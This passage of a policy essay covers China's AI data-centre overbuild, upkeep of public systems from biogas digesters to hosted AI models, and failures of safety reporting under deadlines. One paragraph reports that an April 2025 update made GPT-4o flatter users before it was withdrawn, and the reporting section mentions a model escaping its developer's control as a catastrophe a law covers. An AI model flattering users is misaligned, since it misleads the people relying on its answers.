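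The CAICT figure also seems to leave out most of the country's chips. A chip that is available all year supplies 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion hours corresponds to about 434,000 chips. Buyers in China acquired more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024 alone, according to figures in CAICT's report. The 3.8 billion hours probably omit the big companies' private clusters, which are the busiest. CAICT also says that use varies widely and singles out centres built by local governments and state-owned companies for weak results.

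The research firm SemiAnalysis independently mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres building by building, and its findings support some of this. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call it a "lazy" assumption that China's centres are empty, but they also found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute this partly to the industry having first built for many small customers, whose needs differ from those of AI companies.

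### Short of good chips, with weaker ones to spare

Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle, according to Huxiu. Tencent's president said its capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, less than planned, because it couldn't buy enough chips (China Securities Journal, 2026). American export controls limit imports, and Huxiu estimates that Chinese factories can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand is more than 4.2 million.

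Idle chips elsewhere don't fill the gap because one chip often can't replace another. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) blames incompatible software, weak coordination between suppliers and customers, and poor scheduling. A model written for Nvidia's chips may need weeks of rework to run on Chinese ones. Guancha adds that 1,000 chips with slow connections between them may do less useful work than 200 well-tuned ones. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, adds that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at night, and that the regions with cheap power have few customers.

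The central government has responded by tightening approval for new data centres, Wang and Huxiu report. The industry ministry plans to link computing centres so that customers can use them remotely, with common standards due in 2026 and most public capacity connected by 2028 (CAICT, *智能算力服务研究报告*, 2026). In July 2026 the national planning agency called for "orderly" construction (JRJ, *国家发改委：深入实施“东数西算”工程 统筹布局、有序建设算力设施*, 2026). Its spokesman had said a month earlier that market forces would be decisive (*国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设*, 2026).

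Guangdong province went further in November 2026. It will approve and assess projects partly on their energy use and overall benefits, and convert small, inefficient data centres to serve users nearby, according to TMTPost's *广东：实施存量数据中心优化行动，推动中小型低效数据中心改造为高效边缘算力中心*. Sheng wants a blunter rule, with a yellow warning below 40% utilisation, a red one below 30%, and no new approvals for any area under warning. That rule would at least be based on use, but a centre at 35% could reach 40% by running calculations that nobody needs. Inspectors would therefore have to check customers' payments as well as chip activity.

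### What idle years cost

Most of a centre's yearly cost is fixed: the loan, the building, the staff and the chips' loss of value are the same whether or not anyone uses them. If that cost is $F$, the centre can supply $H$ chip-hours a year and customers use a share $u$ of them, each used hour costs

$$c = \frac{F}{uH}.$$

At 30% utilisation, each chip-hour used costs 3.3 times as much as at full use. Sheng's western centre spends over 30 million yuan a year on operations. Its 1,000 or so chips could supply 8.76 million chip-hours a year, so operations alone cost about 3.4 yuan per chip-hour at full use and 11.4 yuan at 30%. If the chips cost 150 million yuan (an invented price) and last five years, the totals including chips are 6.8 and 22.8 yuan. If newer chips make them worthless after three years, the totals rise to 9.1 and 30.4 yuan. The real multiple is a little below 3.3, because idle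 chips draw less electricity.

Sheng expects AI equipment to last three to five years, and says chips stay competitive for only two or three. Some cloud companies spread the cost over six years in their accounts, which he thinks hides overcapacity for a while. Delays matter more for AI equipment than they did for wind, because a turbine that waited three years for a cable still had most of its working life ahead of it.

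### The case for building too much

Defenders of overbuilding generally admit that it is wasteful. Wang describes the Chinese system as inefficient at earning returns but remarkably effective at industrialising a technology. Her main precedent is electric cars, where about 500 ventures started between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 of them closed once subsidies began to shrink. The survivors had learned to build cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

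Solar is an even better precedent. Panels now cost less than a tenth of their price in early 2011. Pakistan, whose grid is expensive and unreliable, imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, largely because they had become so cheap. Economists can dispute how much of the price drop came from overcapacity rather than better engineering, but the glut clearly forced companies to pass on their savings. The losses fell on Chinese banks, shareholders, workers and taxpayers, and on German and American competitors that failed, not on the Pakistani households that bought panels.

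Demand for AI is also growing fast. China's daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to CAICT. It grew by about 40% in the first three months of 2026, a rate that would nearly quadruple it in a year if sustained, while computing capacity is growing by about two and a half times a year. This comparison somewhat overstates how fast demand is outgrowing supply, because better software and chips reduce the computing needed per token. Tencent's Xie Rendong, who sells computing, told the conference that Yicai Global covered that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (Zhao, 2026) reports a forecast by Inspur and the market researcher IDC that the share of the world's AI computing demand that suppliers can meet will fall from 79% in 2024 to 71% in 2027. Inspur,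 which sells servers, is also the source of the 30% figure, so it has reported a glut in China and predicted a shortage worldwide.

Small centres may even suit the new demand. Training the largest models takes clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but CAICT thinks a centre a tenth of that size or less can adapt smaller models and run finished ones, and most growth is likely to come from running models. A county-level centre in Lichuan, in Hubei province, passed 80% occupancy within three months of offering DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose Lichuan as a model case, though, so its results may not be typical.

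The solar comparison is imperfect, however, because the surplus solar factories made panels that will generate electricity for 25 years or more, whereas a surplus computing centre produces nothing lasting while it has no customers. China's closest AI equivalent to the solar factories is probably its many model developers. Wang counts at least 130 large language models by mid-2023. Their makers then cut prices by more than 90%, and users kept the benefit even where the developer failed.

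A lasting national glut of AI computing looks unlikely. Large, well-connected clusters are already full, and many ordinary ones will probably fill too. But many of the local centres with weak chips and no customers are likely to reach the end of their useful lives before they find any.

### How to tell, and what it means for reliability

National average utilisation will be a poor guide, because a few large private clusters can raise it while hundreds of county centres sit idle. A better test would be to track the centres that local governments opened in 2024 and 2025 and count the hours that customers paid for, without subsidy, in each of their first three years. If the optimists are right, those hours should climb well before the chips are obsolete. Rents for older chips should also hold up, which is easier to track with a price index launched in Shanghai in November 2026. Newer projects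 should have signed customers before construction starts, which Sheng says was not true of some earlier ones. The pessimists would expect cities to refinance loans on half-empty centres and still buy new chips for them.

Overcapacity is weak evidence about reliability. Most surplus solar panels work well, and competition made the average panel more efficient. But companies that sell below cost have to cut spending, and quality may suffer. Kiwa PVEL, an American solar testing laboratory, reported in 2025 that the share of manufacturers failing at least one of its tests had risen from the year before. Thinner glass and new cell designs may explain some of the failures, so price pressure is a plausible but unproven cause.

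Speed did more obvious harm in wind power. On 24 February 2011, a cable fault at a wind farm near Jiuquan, in Gansu province, briefly lowered the voltage on the local grid. Many turbines there lacked the equipment to stay connected through such a dip, which an inspector counting installed turbines would not have noticed. The dip caused 598 of them to shut down almost together.

Spare computing capacity could make AI services more reliable, because a hospital could switch to another data centre if its usual one failed. But the hospital's software would have to run on the other centre's chips, and in China it often would not. The half-empty centre would also need engineers on duty and money for repairs, and an operator whose centre earns a third of what it costs has good reason to spend less on both.

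## Who maintains the equipment after the campaign ends?

Equipment in daily use can go without repairs, just as an idle computing centre can. Upkeep doesn't count toward a campaign's installation goal, and its cost grows with every site. Suppose a province has 100 million yuan a year for a system that costs 1 million yuan per site to install and 0.2 million a year to keep working. In the first year it installs 100 sites. In the second, upkeep takes 20 million, which leaves enough for 80 more, and in the third it can afford only 64. After five years, an official who pays for upkeep has 336 working sites and has reported fewer new ones each year, while an official who skips upkeep has reported 100 new sites every year, or 500 in all.

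How many of the 500 sites still work depends on how long a site lasts without upkeep. If it lasts two years, only the newest 200 are running. If it lasts four, 400 are running, and the official who skipped upkeep has more working sites, as well as more sites on record, than one who did the upkeep. Skipping upkeep can therefore be sensible for equipment that fails slowly or will soon be obsolete. But the official who chose to skip it has often changed posts by the time anyone finds out whether that was the right choice.

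### Seven million biogas digesters

A household biogas digester is a sealed tank, usually underground, in which bacteria break down manure without air and give off methane for cooking. The family has to keep feeding it, clear out the sludge and replace worn hoses. If the tank cracks, the gas escapes and the family can't use it to cook.

Mao called for nationwide biogas in 1958, but only a few southern provinces built digesters, and not many. EcoTipping Points, an online collection of environmental case studies, blames a lack of technical support. Ten years later some farmers in Sichuan worked out a design that didn't leak, and in the early 1970s the provincial government spread it through a programme centred on technical training. Digesters then went up across the country. Many were poor, according to Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies (NIES), which cites immature technology,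 cheap building materials and a lack of proper management.

Slides from the Wilson Center, an American think tank, give a total of 7 million biogas digesters and report that 30% were abandoned or underused in the 1980s. energypedia's *Biogas Technology in China* says that about 5 million were in good working order, which is close to the remaining 70%. The two figures may come from the same Chinese source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The state cut its subsidy from two-thirds of the cost to one-third, and when it stopped paying, the number of new digesters fell sharply. Construction recovered when funding resumed. The government spent 6 billion yuan on biogas in the late 1990s, and by the end of the decade 9.8 million digesters were in operation.

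Losing 30% was moderate by comparison with the United States, where universities and farmers built about 140 farm digesters in the same period without any quota. Owners had abandoned 85% of them by the mid-1980s, according to Dialogue Earth's *Chinese farmers have been capturing a potent greenhouse gas for decades*. Fuel had become cheap again, so a farmer lost little by giving up. A Sichuan family cooked three meals a day on its digester, and the alternative was firewood from hillsides that villagers had already stripped. Like the fast-food franchisees in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper, the family bore the loss if it neglected the equipment.

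The drive of the 2000s was much larger. By 2013 it had reached around 100 million people, or a quarter of rural households, according to *Domestic biogas in a changing China*, a report from the International Institute for Environment and Development. The institute was already asking whether biogas could still meet those households' needs. Many villagers had switched to bottled gas or electricity, kept fewer pigs, and had sons and daughters working in the cities. In its biogas plan for 2016 to 2020, the government admitted that families were using household digesters less and abandoning more of them. By then central funding had moved to large plants. Surveys of the newer digesters mostly cover a few counties each and disagree widely, so any national failure rate to compare with the 30% would be a guess.

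Some of the 1970s digesters needed a better mason, but many of the later ones were no longer needed, and repairing them would have wasted money. A World Bank project in five provinces dealt with the first problem by setting up a technical service at every level from province to village and training both technicians and farmers (*China Eco-Farming Project Turns Wastes into Clean Fuel*, World Bank, 2016).

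### The clean-up of government apps

Software needs maintenance too, as Chinese officials found out. In the 2010s the State Council urged departments to move their services onto phones, as CAICT's *政务服务移动APP发展情况研究报告* records, and bureaus across the country commissioned their own apps. No national total of these apps is available. The larger figures that circulate, such as the one in GMT8 Press' *Organizational personnel disclosure* (2025), count work chat groups as well as apps.

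Many apps made officials check in, upload screenshots or collect points. Users of a 2019 app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas, or their children, soon found ways to earn points without reading anything, according to China Media Project's *Fingertip Formalism* (2024). Many other online services stood idle, according to a magazine cited by China Daily in 2023.

In December 2023 the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission ordered a clean-up of "formalism at the fingertips", using the party's word for going through the motions. It allowed one to two years to set up registration, evaluation and closure, and three to five years to build supervision that would stop the problem from coming back. Shanghai closed its separate traffic police app in April 2024 and moved the services into a city app. Xinhua reporters Xiong, Liu and Wang (2026) wrote that authorities had closed or merged more than 3,700 similar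 or little-used apps, and that departments launched 93.3% fewer new ones in 2025 than in 2024.

The clean-up brought relief. One official in a southern city told the magazine China Newsweek (2025) that the number of apps he had to use had fallen from five or six to one or two. Other officials said that the drive against formalism had produced new formalism, a familiar risk when officials run a clean-up as a campaign.

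CAICT's *数字政府建设发展研究报告(2025年)* (2025) gives the clearest account of why the systems decayed. Some areas pursued a high "project go-live rate" and neglected platforms after launch, when maintenance funding could lapse and technical teams could break up. Evaluators looked mainly at the construction stage. CAICT argues for fewer, shared systems, so it has a reason to emphasize the faults of scattered ones. But it also reports that some departments shut apps without properly telling users or dealing with the stored data, which left officials with dead links and a risk of leaks.

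In June 2026 the commission's office published a draft compulsory standard for government apps. It would bar departments from using download or installation rates to rank or assess anyone, according to *政务App多头采集、过度留痕* (Li and Huang, 2026). Yet AI Plus sets much the same kind of figure as a national goal for smart devices and agents.

### What upkeep means for an AI system

Suppose a city office uses a hosted AI model to read 100,000 letters a year about housing benefit and copy the details into case files. The model passed its tests in January. After that, the system needs four kinds of work, even if the office changes nothing.

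**The supplier retires the model.** Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. In August 2025 it announced that it would retire Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, about 16 months after the first version came out. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April and switched it off in July. An office that sets its budget once a year can easily face a replacement it hasn't budgeted for.

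Benefit letters change when a rule changes or a form is redesigned, so the model receives material unlike its test cases. Engineers call the resulting gradual loss of accuracy "drift." *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) warns that a military AI system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later. The paper proposes a framework and has no field data, but the same mechanism applies to benefit letters.

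Prompts and connected software can break when a model is replaced. For example, the old model might write 4 March 2027 as 2027-03-04, while its replacement writes 04/03/2027, which the case system reads as 3 April. The new model could put the wrong date in thousands of files even if it is more capable in every respect.

Someone has to test the system again. A clerk might run 400 old letters with known answers through it and check the results, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. If the system is right 95% of the time, the measured score will usually fall between about 93% and 97% by chance. The test would reveal a large drop in accuracy, but it could easily miss a drop of one percentage point, which means 1,000 more wrong files a year. Narrowing the range to about one point either way would take some 1,800 letters and nearly four weeks of the clerk's time.

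A survey of AI agents in use suggests that maintenance work is common and still largely manual. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They reported that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models, which leaves them exposed when suppliers retire those models, and that 74% depended mainly on people to judge the results.

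Logs make maintenance easier because they let a clerk who finds a wrong date trace where it came from. The Chinese draft standard would require AI agents in government apps to record their decision steps, the tools they call and the data they use. Browne and Bailey add that buyers need contracts that let them inspect and update a model.

### Who pays for the work?

Governments do pay for software upkeep. American federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and the Government Accountability Office has long reported that about 80% of it goes to running and maintaining existing systems. But much of that money keeps very old systems running, and a new AI tool has to compete with them for it.

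In July 2025 GAO reported that the generative AI uses listed by 11 agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The agencies told GAO that they had trouble finding the technical resources and budget they needed. In March 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, a unit that built and repaired software for other agencies. A month later, in its memorandum on AI adoption, OMB ordered agencies to test and monitor their high-impact systems, work that the dismissed 18F staff were among the best suited to do.

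The UK House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that an estimated 28% of central government systems were outdated. Of the 72 highest-risk systems, 21 had no money for repairs. About half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Departments can't budget to maintain systems they haven't listed, and by January 2025 they had published only 33 entries in the public register of their algorithms.

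In China, the poorest places have the most trouble maintaining their systems. CAICT says that poorer regions, where the province usually builds one system for everyone, lack the funds, specialists and security staff to keep it running. The South China Morning Post found that dozens of cities announced plans to cut websites, social media accounts and apps as budgets shrank. Cutting services that few people used was probably the right decision.

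### When the supplier closes

An agency with money and staff can still lose a system if its supplier can no longer support it. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot for pupils and parents, under a contract worth up to $6 million with a start-up called AllHere. Three months later AllHere furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had already paid about $3 million, switched the chatbot off.

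A hosted AI service stops working when the supplier shuts down its servers. A model on an agency's own servers keeps working without repairs until something connected to it changes. If anyone may download the model, another firm can take over, though that firm still needs the old prompts, records and test cases.

China is often said to have many such orphans. Wang writes that people in Chinese finance cite roughly 80,000 AI companies that dissolved or deregistered within two years. The number seems to come from Sun's *Nearly 80,000 Chinese AI-related Firms Disappear Since ChatGPT Launch* (2024), so it was about two years old by 2026. TrendForce's *AI Bubble in China* (2024) gives the exact count. Of 878,000 firms that registered between 30 November 2022 and 29 July 2024, 78,612 had deregistered or had an abnormal status. A firm can get an abnormal status just by failing to file its annual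 report.

The number is therefore real but is weak evidence about suppliers. It covers any firm that registered as AI-related, and Sun counted 1.8 million of those in operation. The industry ministry recognised about 4,500 AI companies at the time, and more than 6,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). Most of the 80,000 can't have been firms of that kind.

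The 9% closure rate is not high either. Sun cites an average life of three to five years for small Chinese companies. If firms closed at a steady rate, that would mean 15 to 23% of those founded over a 20-month period had closed by the end of it. Digital Watch's *China sees surge in new AI companies* reports a similar loss of about 10%, with about 419,000 of the 467,000 firms registered in the peak year still active. New firms also keep opening, including 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026).

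The risk to public bodies comes from a much smaller group, the companies that sell them models and tools. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2024 that China had more than 200 large models with hardly any users. Even a supplier with satisfied customers could fail because of a contract term that Wang describes. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a stock market listing date, and funds have begun to enforce this term aggressively.

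### Is hosted software cheaper to maintain?

Repairing seven million biogas digesters means sending masons to seven million yards, while a hosting company can repair its software once for all its users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. It withdrew the update for everyone within days, and no customer needed a technician. Soviet factories waiting for parts for a broken mainframe could not be helped this way.

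A hosted service still leaves some work at each site. Let $F$ be the supplier's yearly upkeep, shared by $n$ sites, $k$ the number of changes a year and $r$ the cost of retesting one site after a change. Hosting costs each site

$$\frac{F}{n} + kr$$

a year, against $c$ for a site that maintains its own system. Take 1,000 offices, 30 staff-months of work by the supplier, 0.1 staff-month for each local test and 0.5 staff-month for an office that does everything itself. With two changes a year, hosting costs 0.23 staff-month per office, less than half as much. With five, it costs 0.53 and the saving has gone.

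But if all 1,000 offices use the same prompts, forms and connections, one team can test for all of them and the second term is close to zero. The argument for hosting is very strong for a standard tool that drafts letters, and weaker where each office has adapted the tool to its own records. The argument holds only if the supplier stays in business and someone does the tests, because a fault in one update can reach every office at once.

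China's experience with shared platforms supports the same conclusion. Fujian province merged more than 100 systems for receiving applications into one and reported saving over 10 million yuan. The city of Suining combined 40 systems and reported that it now fixes faults within two hours. Local governments submitted these cases to CAICT as examples of good practice. In the same study, CAICT warns that some provincial teams can't cope with the load, so apps respond slowly and repairs are delayed. National guidance from 2025 recommends the same arrangement for AI, with one place deploying a model and many others reusing it. A province that follows it will need enough staff for the weeks when a supplier retires a model and every county's tests are due at the same time.

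## Does safety reporting survive a political deadline?

An office that retests its AI system after every change will miss any fault that its test letters don't expose. The people who use the system or receive its decisions will encounter those faults first, and the faults will be fixed only if someone records them and someone else acts on the record.

Under a political deadline, officials may get a clear warning and carry on because stopping would mean missing the date. That problem calls for somebody with the power to stop the programme. Failures may also go unrecorded, which leaves even conscientious officials with nothing to act on, so the programme also needs a measurement that the implementer doesn't control.

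### Four deaths in Australian roofs

In February 2009, during the global financial crisis, the Australian government announced that it would pay to insulate the ceilings of more than two million homes within two and a half years. It wanted the Home Insulation Program to create jobs quickly for less skilled workers and, secondarily, to save energy. The programme was a campaign in most respects, although private installers did the work. The environment department asked for five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Home Insulation Program* (2010). The government refused because a slow programme would not stimulate the economy in time.

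Until the end of June, householders paid an installer and claimed back up to A$1,600. From July the government paid installers directly and set no limit on the number of claims. Householders who paid nothing had much less reason to ask what was in the roof. Payments rose from about 3,500 a week to about 37,000, and the industry grew from around 200 firms to more than 10,800. Only supervisors needed a qualification or experience, and they did not have to prove it until September.

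Officials had already heard about the worst danger, which was electrocution. Foil insulation conducts electricity, so a metal staple driven through it into a live cable can electrify the whole sheet. Three people in New Zealand had died that way in 2007. Peter Ruz, an industry representative, raised the deaths with officials at a meeting on 18 February 2009, two weeks after the announcement. "We had been told not to rock the boat," he later testified, according to SBS. RNZ's *NZ deaths warning ignored* (2014) reports that a senior official, Kevin Keeffe, told the same inquiry his department had discounted the warning because New Zealand's scheme was different. His distinction had some basis, since ANAO describes the New Zealand deaths as do-it-yourself jobs under floors, but a staple can electrify foil in a ceiling in the same way.

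In April 2009 the department itself listed 18 extreme or high risks, including fire, poor workmanship and fraud. State agencies also told it that unskilled labour would make bad installations more likely. The department planned to control many of these risks through audits, but Farnsworth (2014) notes in *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* that a robust audit system was not working until after the first death.

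Matthew Fuller died on 14 October 2009 when he drove a metal staple through a cable. The environment minister, Peter Garrett, banned metal staples on 2 November but left foil in the programme while he looked into the circumstances, because the industry disagreed about it. Two more installers, Rueben Barnes and Marcus Wilson, died in November, one from an electric shock and one from the heat. On 4 February 2010 Mitchell Sweeney died while fixing foil with the banned metal staples. Garrett banned foil five days later, according to The New Daily (2014), and the government closed the programme on 19 February. The staple ban depended on thousands of new firms obeying it in places that inspectors rarely saw.

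A royal commission under Ian Hanger reported in 2014 that the deaths were avoidable. Hanger refused to blame any one error and identified seven failings, including the conflict between insulating homes and stimulating the economy, the relaxed training rules, and the government's reliance on states and employers to police safety. According to The Conversation, he did not confirm opposition politicians' claims that the prime minister and Garrett had received personal warnings. Garrett said public servants never mentioned the danger to him before Fuller died. If so, the warning stopped one or two levels below him. *Pink Batts and Robodebt*, from the podcast The Westminster Tradition, points out that another department was devising Robodebt in the month the report came out.

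The deadline had a real justification, because the programme created an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 jobs in a downturn and a five-year rollout could not have done so in time. But New Zealand had left foil out of its subsidy scheme, and Australia could have done the same without delaying any jobs. So haste explains the late audits and thin training better than it explains the use of foil, which had more to do with officials treating an awkward fact as an obstacle to the meeting.

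### Was the insulation more dangerous than before?

Defenders of the programme argued that it had lowered the rate of fires. ANAO counted 207 fire incidents by August 2010, including cases of smouldering, among about 1.1 million roofs. A reader's comment on Club Troppo's *The Audit Office, 'Pink Batts', Venality and Perfidy* (2010) cites an analysis in which the industry had one fire for every 765 installations before the programme. Installations then grew 18.7-fold and fires 2.3-fold, which would make installations under the programme about eight times safer than earlier ones.

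That comparison divides each year's fires by the same year's installations, so it greatly exaggerates the pre-programme risk if many of the earlier fires broke out in houses insulated years before. The blog Grog's Gamut (2011) quotes figures, based on work by the national science agency CSIRO, that divide by the number of insulated households instead. On that basis, the normal rate was about 2.4 fires per 100,000 households a year. The programme's 207 incidents come to about 19 per 100,000 roofs, most of them insulated for less than a year, which is about eight times the normal rate.

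The truth is probably between the two, because new insulation seems to be riskier in its first months whoever installs it. The rate had fallen back to about 2.5 fires per 100,000 in homes that had had the insulation for a year or more. The argument depends on the first-year rate before 2009, which nobody seems to know.

The inspections couldn't show the overall quality of the work because inspectors had mostly gone where they expected trouble. Of the 13,808 roofs they had checked by March 2010, 29% had some defect, from untidy work to serious hazards, but ANAO warns that this was not a representative sample. The Labor politician Mark Dreyfus explained that the government later declined to publish results from its follow-up inspections because they were also unrepresentative, and because publication could alarm people and disrupt the industry. The statistical objection was sound, but the government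 could have met it by inspecting a few hundred roofs picked at random. It was already spending an estimated A$424 million on checks and repairs, more than a quarter of what the insulation had cost.

### A signal that stayed green

Australia's warnings came from people. At Wenzhou, in eastern China, the equipment that should have given the warning was itself faulty.

Railway engineers try to make signals fail safe, which means a broken signal should show red. On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning blew a fuse in a control unit at Wenzhou South station. The unit could no longer detect trains on part of the line, but it kept using its last reading, which showed the track as empty. A signal behind a stationary train therefore stayed green, and another high-speed train ran into the back of it. Forty people died and 172 were injured.

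Staff knew for about an hour that something was wrong. Railway Gazette reports that, according to the official inquiry, a station technician noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed a fourth, which falsely showed green. The investigators blamed serious design flaws in the equipment, weak safety procedures and a poor emergency response (Han, 2012). They also criticized how officials had bought the equipment, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). The Ministry of Railways planned the network's rapid expansion, ran the trains and approved the equipment, so nobody outside it was in a good position to refuse a doubtful design.

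A railway built slowly could also have had a faulty circuit, so Wenzhou is weaker evidence about deadlines than the insulation programme, where the department asked for more time and didn't get it.

The government responded quickly. The railways minister apologised the next day, dismissed three officials and ordered a two-month safety check of the network. *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011) reports that China's cabinet decided on 10 August to lower train speeds. Lines built for 350 km/h were limited to 300 km/h, and lines built for 250 km/h to 200 km/h. The inquiry was slower. Investigators missed target dates in September and November before publishing their findings on 28 December. They held 54 people responsible and criticised the ministry because it "did not issue information in time", according to SHINE's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash*.

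The government had staked its prestige on fast trains, but after the crash it slowed them down and published an account that embarrassed it. Passengers had posted about the crash online within minutes, and officials could hardly leave 40 deaths on a railway viaduct out of the statistics, whereas most safety failures are easier to omit.

### Deaths that stop at the limit

In 2004 the Chinese government began setting annual "death ceilings" for every province, which were limits on accidental deaths in various categories. Exceeding a ceiling hurt provincial officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) examined whether the reported death counts looked genuine.

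Fisman and Wang's test needs no outside data. It divides a province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so 396 deaths against a ceiling of 400 gives 0.99. Accidents don't stop when a province reaches its ceiling, so if everyone counts honestly, about as many provinces should land just above 1 as just below it. They found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accident.

A sharp break at exactly the permitted number of deaths is easier to produce by falsifying records, for example by recording a worker's death as an illness, than by preventing deaths. Officials nearing their limit surely did close dangerous mines or put more police on the roads in some places, but such precautions can't control the total that precisely. A province on course for 400 deaths a year would expect about 33 in December, and chance alone would commonly move that figure by five or six either way, so even a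 province that was trying hard would often finish a few over. Fisman and Wang call their evidence suggestive of manipulation, which seems about right.

Fisman and Wang's method detects false reports near the limit, but it can't measure how much of the overall improvement was false. China's official count of accidental deaths fell from about 137,000 in 2004 to about 72,000 in 2012, and much of that fall may well be real. The provinces that extended the incentives to city officials reported the largest falls. Fisman and Wang interpret this as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce one another. But a city official with a reason to prevent deaths also has a reason to underreport them, and reported deaths alone can't distinguish the two effects.

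### The day the air got worse on paper

To measure the size of the distortion, a researcher needs a second reading of the same thing. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) had one for Chinese air pollution in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* Until 2012 or so, Chinese cities measured their own pollution and sent the figures to the central government, which didn't check them. A city could drop its worst hours or write down a lower number. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time. The instruments that measured PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, stayed the same, so the main change was in who handled the data.

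They collected the exact switching date for 123 cities with 654 stations and looked for a jump on that day. In simplified form, they estimated

$$P_{it} = \beta\,D_{it} + f(d_{it}) + \text{weather}_{it} + \text{station}_i + \text{month}_t + u_{it},$$

where $P_{it}$ is the pollution that station $i$ reported on day $t$, $D_{it}$ is 1 once the station is automated and 0 before, $d_{it}$ is the number of days since the switch, and $f$ captures any gradual trend. The remaining terms remove the effects of weather, place and season, and $u_{it}$ is whatever is left. The coefficient $\beta$ is then the overnight jump.

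Reported pollution jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre when monitoring was automated, against an average of 99.5 afterwards, so roughly a third of the pollution had been missing from the earlier reports. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump at the same time, so the air had not changed. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis with different weather data and controls, and the result held. They found a jump in the satellite data for one subsample, but it was too small to matter.

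Under-reporting varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities that could be tested individually, 33 showed clear under-reporting, and in 12 of those the jump exceeded 75 micrograms. The tests did not establish any under-reporting in the other 41. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more, so the figures were least reliable where the air was worst. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch, though a public information drive at the same time may account for some of the increase.

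Lying may not explain all of the jump. The new system also required 20 hours of readings for a valid day instead of 12, so a city that had accidentally lost readings from its smoggy hours would have shown a jump too. Either way, the earlier figures would have misled someone deciding whether to buy a mask.

A central government that relied only on the reports would have concluded that pollution rose by half on the day monitoring improved. Ranking cities by reported pollution would have punished those that improved their monitoring first. A ministry that ranks its offices by AI errors and then asks them to look harder will likewise see reported errors rise and punish the offices that look harder first.

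### Who has to report an AI failure?

In 2026 the legal duties to report AI failures fall mostly on the companies that make AI, and they mostly cover disasters.

| Where | Who reports, and to whom | What and how fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Makers of the most capable general models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
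| European Union | Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in benefit decisions, to a national authority | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 for a death | Set by each country |
| United States | Makers of the largest models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
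| United States | Companies with automated vehicles, to the federal road safety agency | Serious crashes within five days | Civil fines |
| China | Network operators, to cyberspace and police authorities | Significant network incidents, within one hour for critical infrastructure and four for ordinary operators | Heavier punishment for hiding or delaying a report |

European reporting rules go furthest in covering ordinary public services. Under the AI Act of 2024, a serious incident includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so an AI system wrongly cutting off somebody's benefits could qualify. A public body using the system would have to report the incident to the supplier and the authorities. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for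 uses like benefits. Until those rules apply, the duty to report covers little.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophes, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and injures someone, but not a clerk's tool that misreads dates. Federal agencies monitor their own high-impact systems under OMB's 2025 memorandum, which creates no public register of failures. The vehicle rule is the most developed American reporting duty, probably because a crash is easy to define and leaves physical evidence.

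China has the shortest reporting deadlines. Its rules on network incidents, which took effect in November 2025, cover attacks, breakdowns and lost data. Providers of generative AI must also report illegal content they find their services producing. Neither requirement clearly covers a system that runs smoothly but gives wrong answers. AI Plus has no safety targets and doesn't close this gap.

All three sets of rules have a weakness we would expect from Fisman and Wang's study. The implementer or the supplier decides whether an event counts as serious, and often whether AI caused it. Tougher penalties give them more reason to report, but also more reason to decide that the event wasn't serious. American pilots, by contrast, have been able since 1976 to report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator usually waives its penalty for an accidental violation that the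 pilot has reported promptly. None of the duties in the table gives similar protection to a clerk who notices a fault.

### What incident databases catch

Public databases fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, both rely largely on news coverage. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) draws on OECD work to argue that media reports can serve as an early warning but don't measure how much harm occurs. Coverage follows the public's interest, which has lately focused on deepfakes, fraud and child safety.

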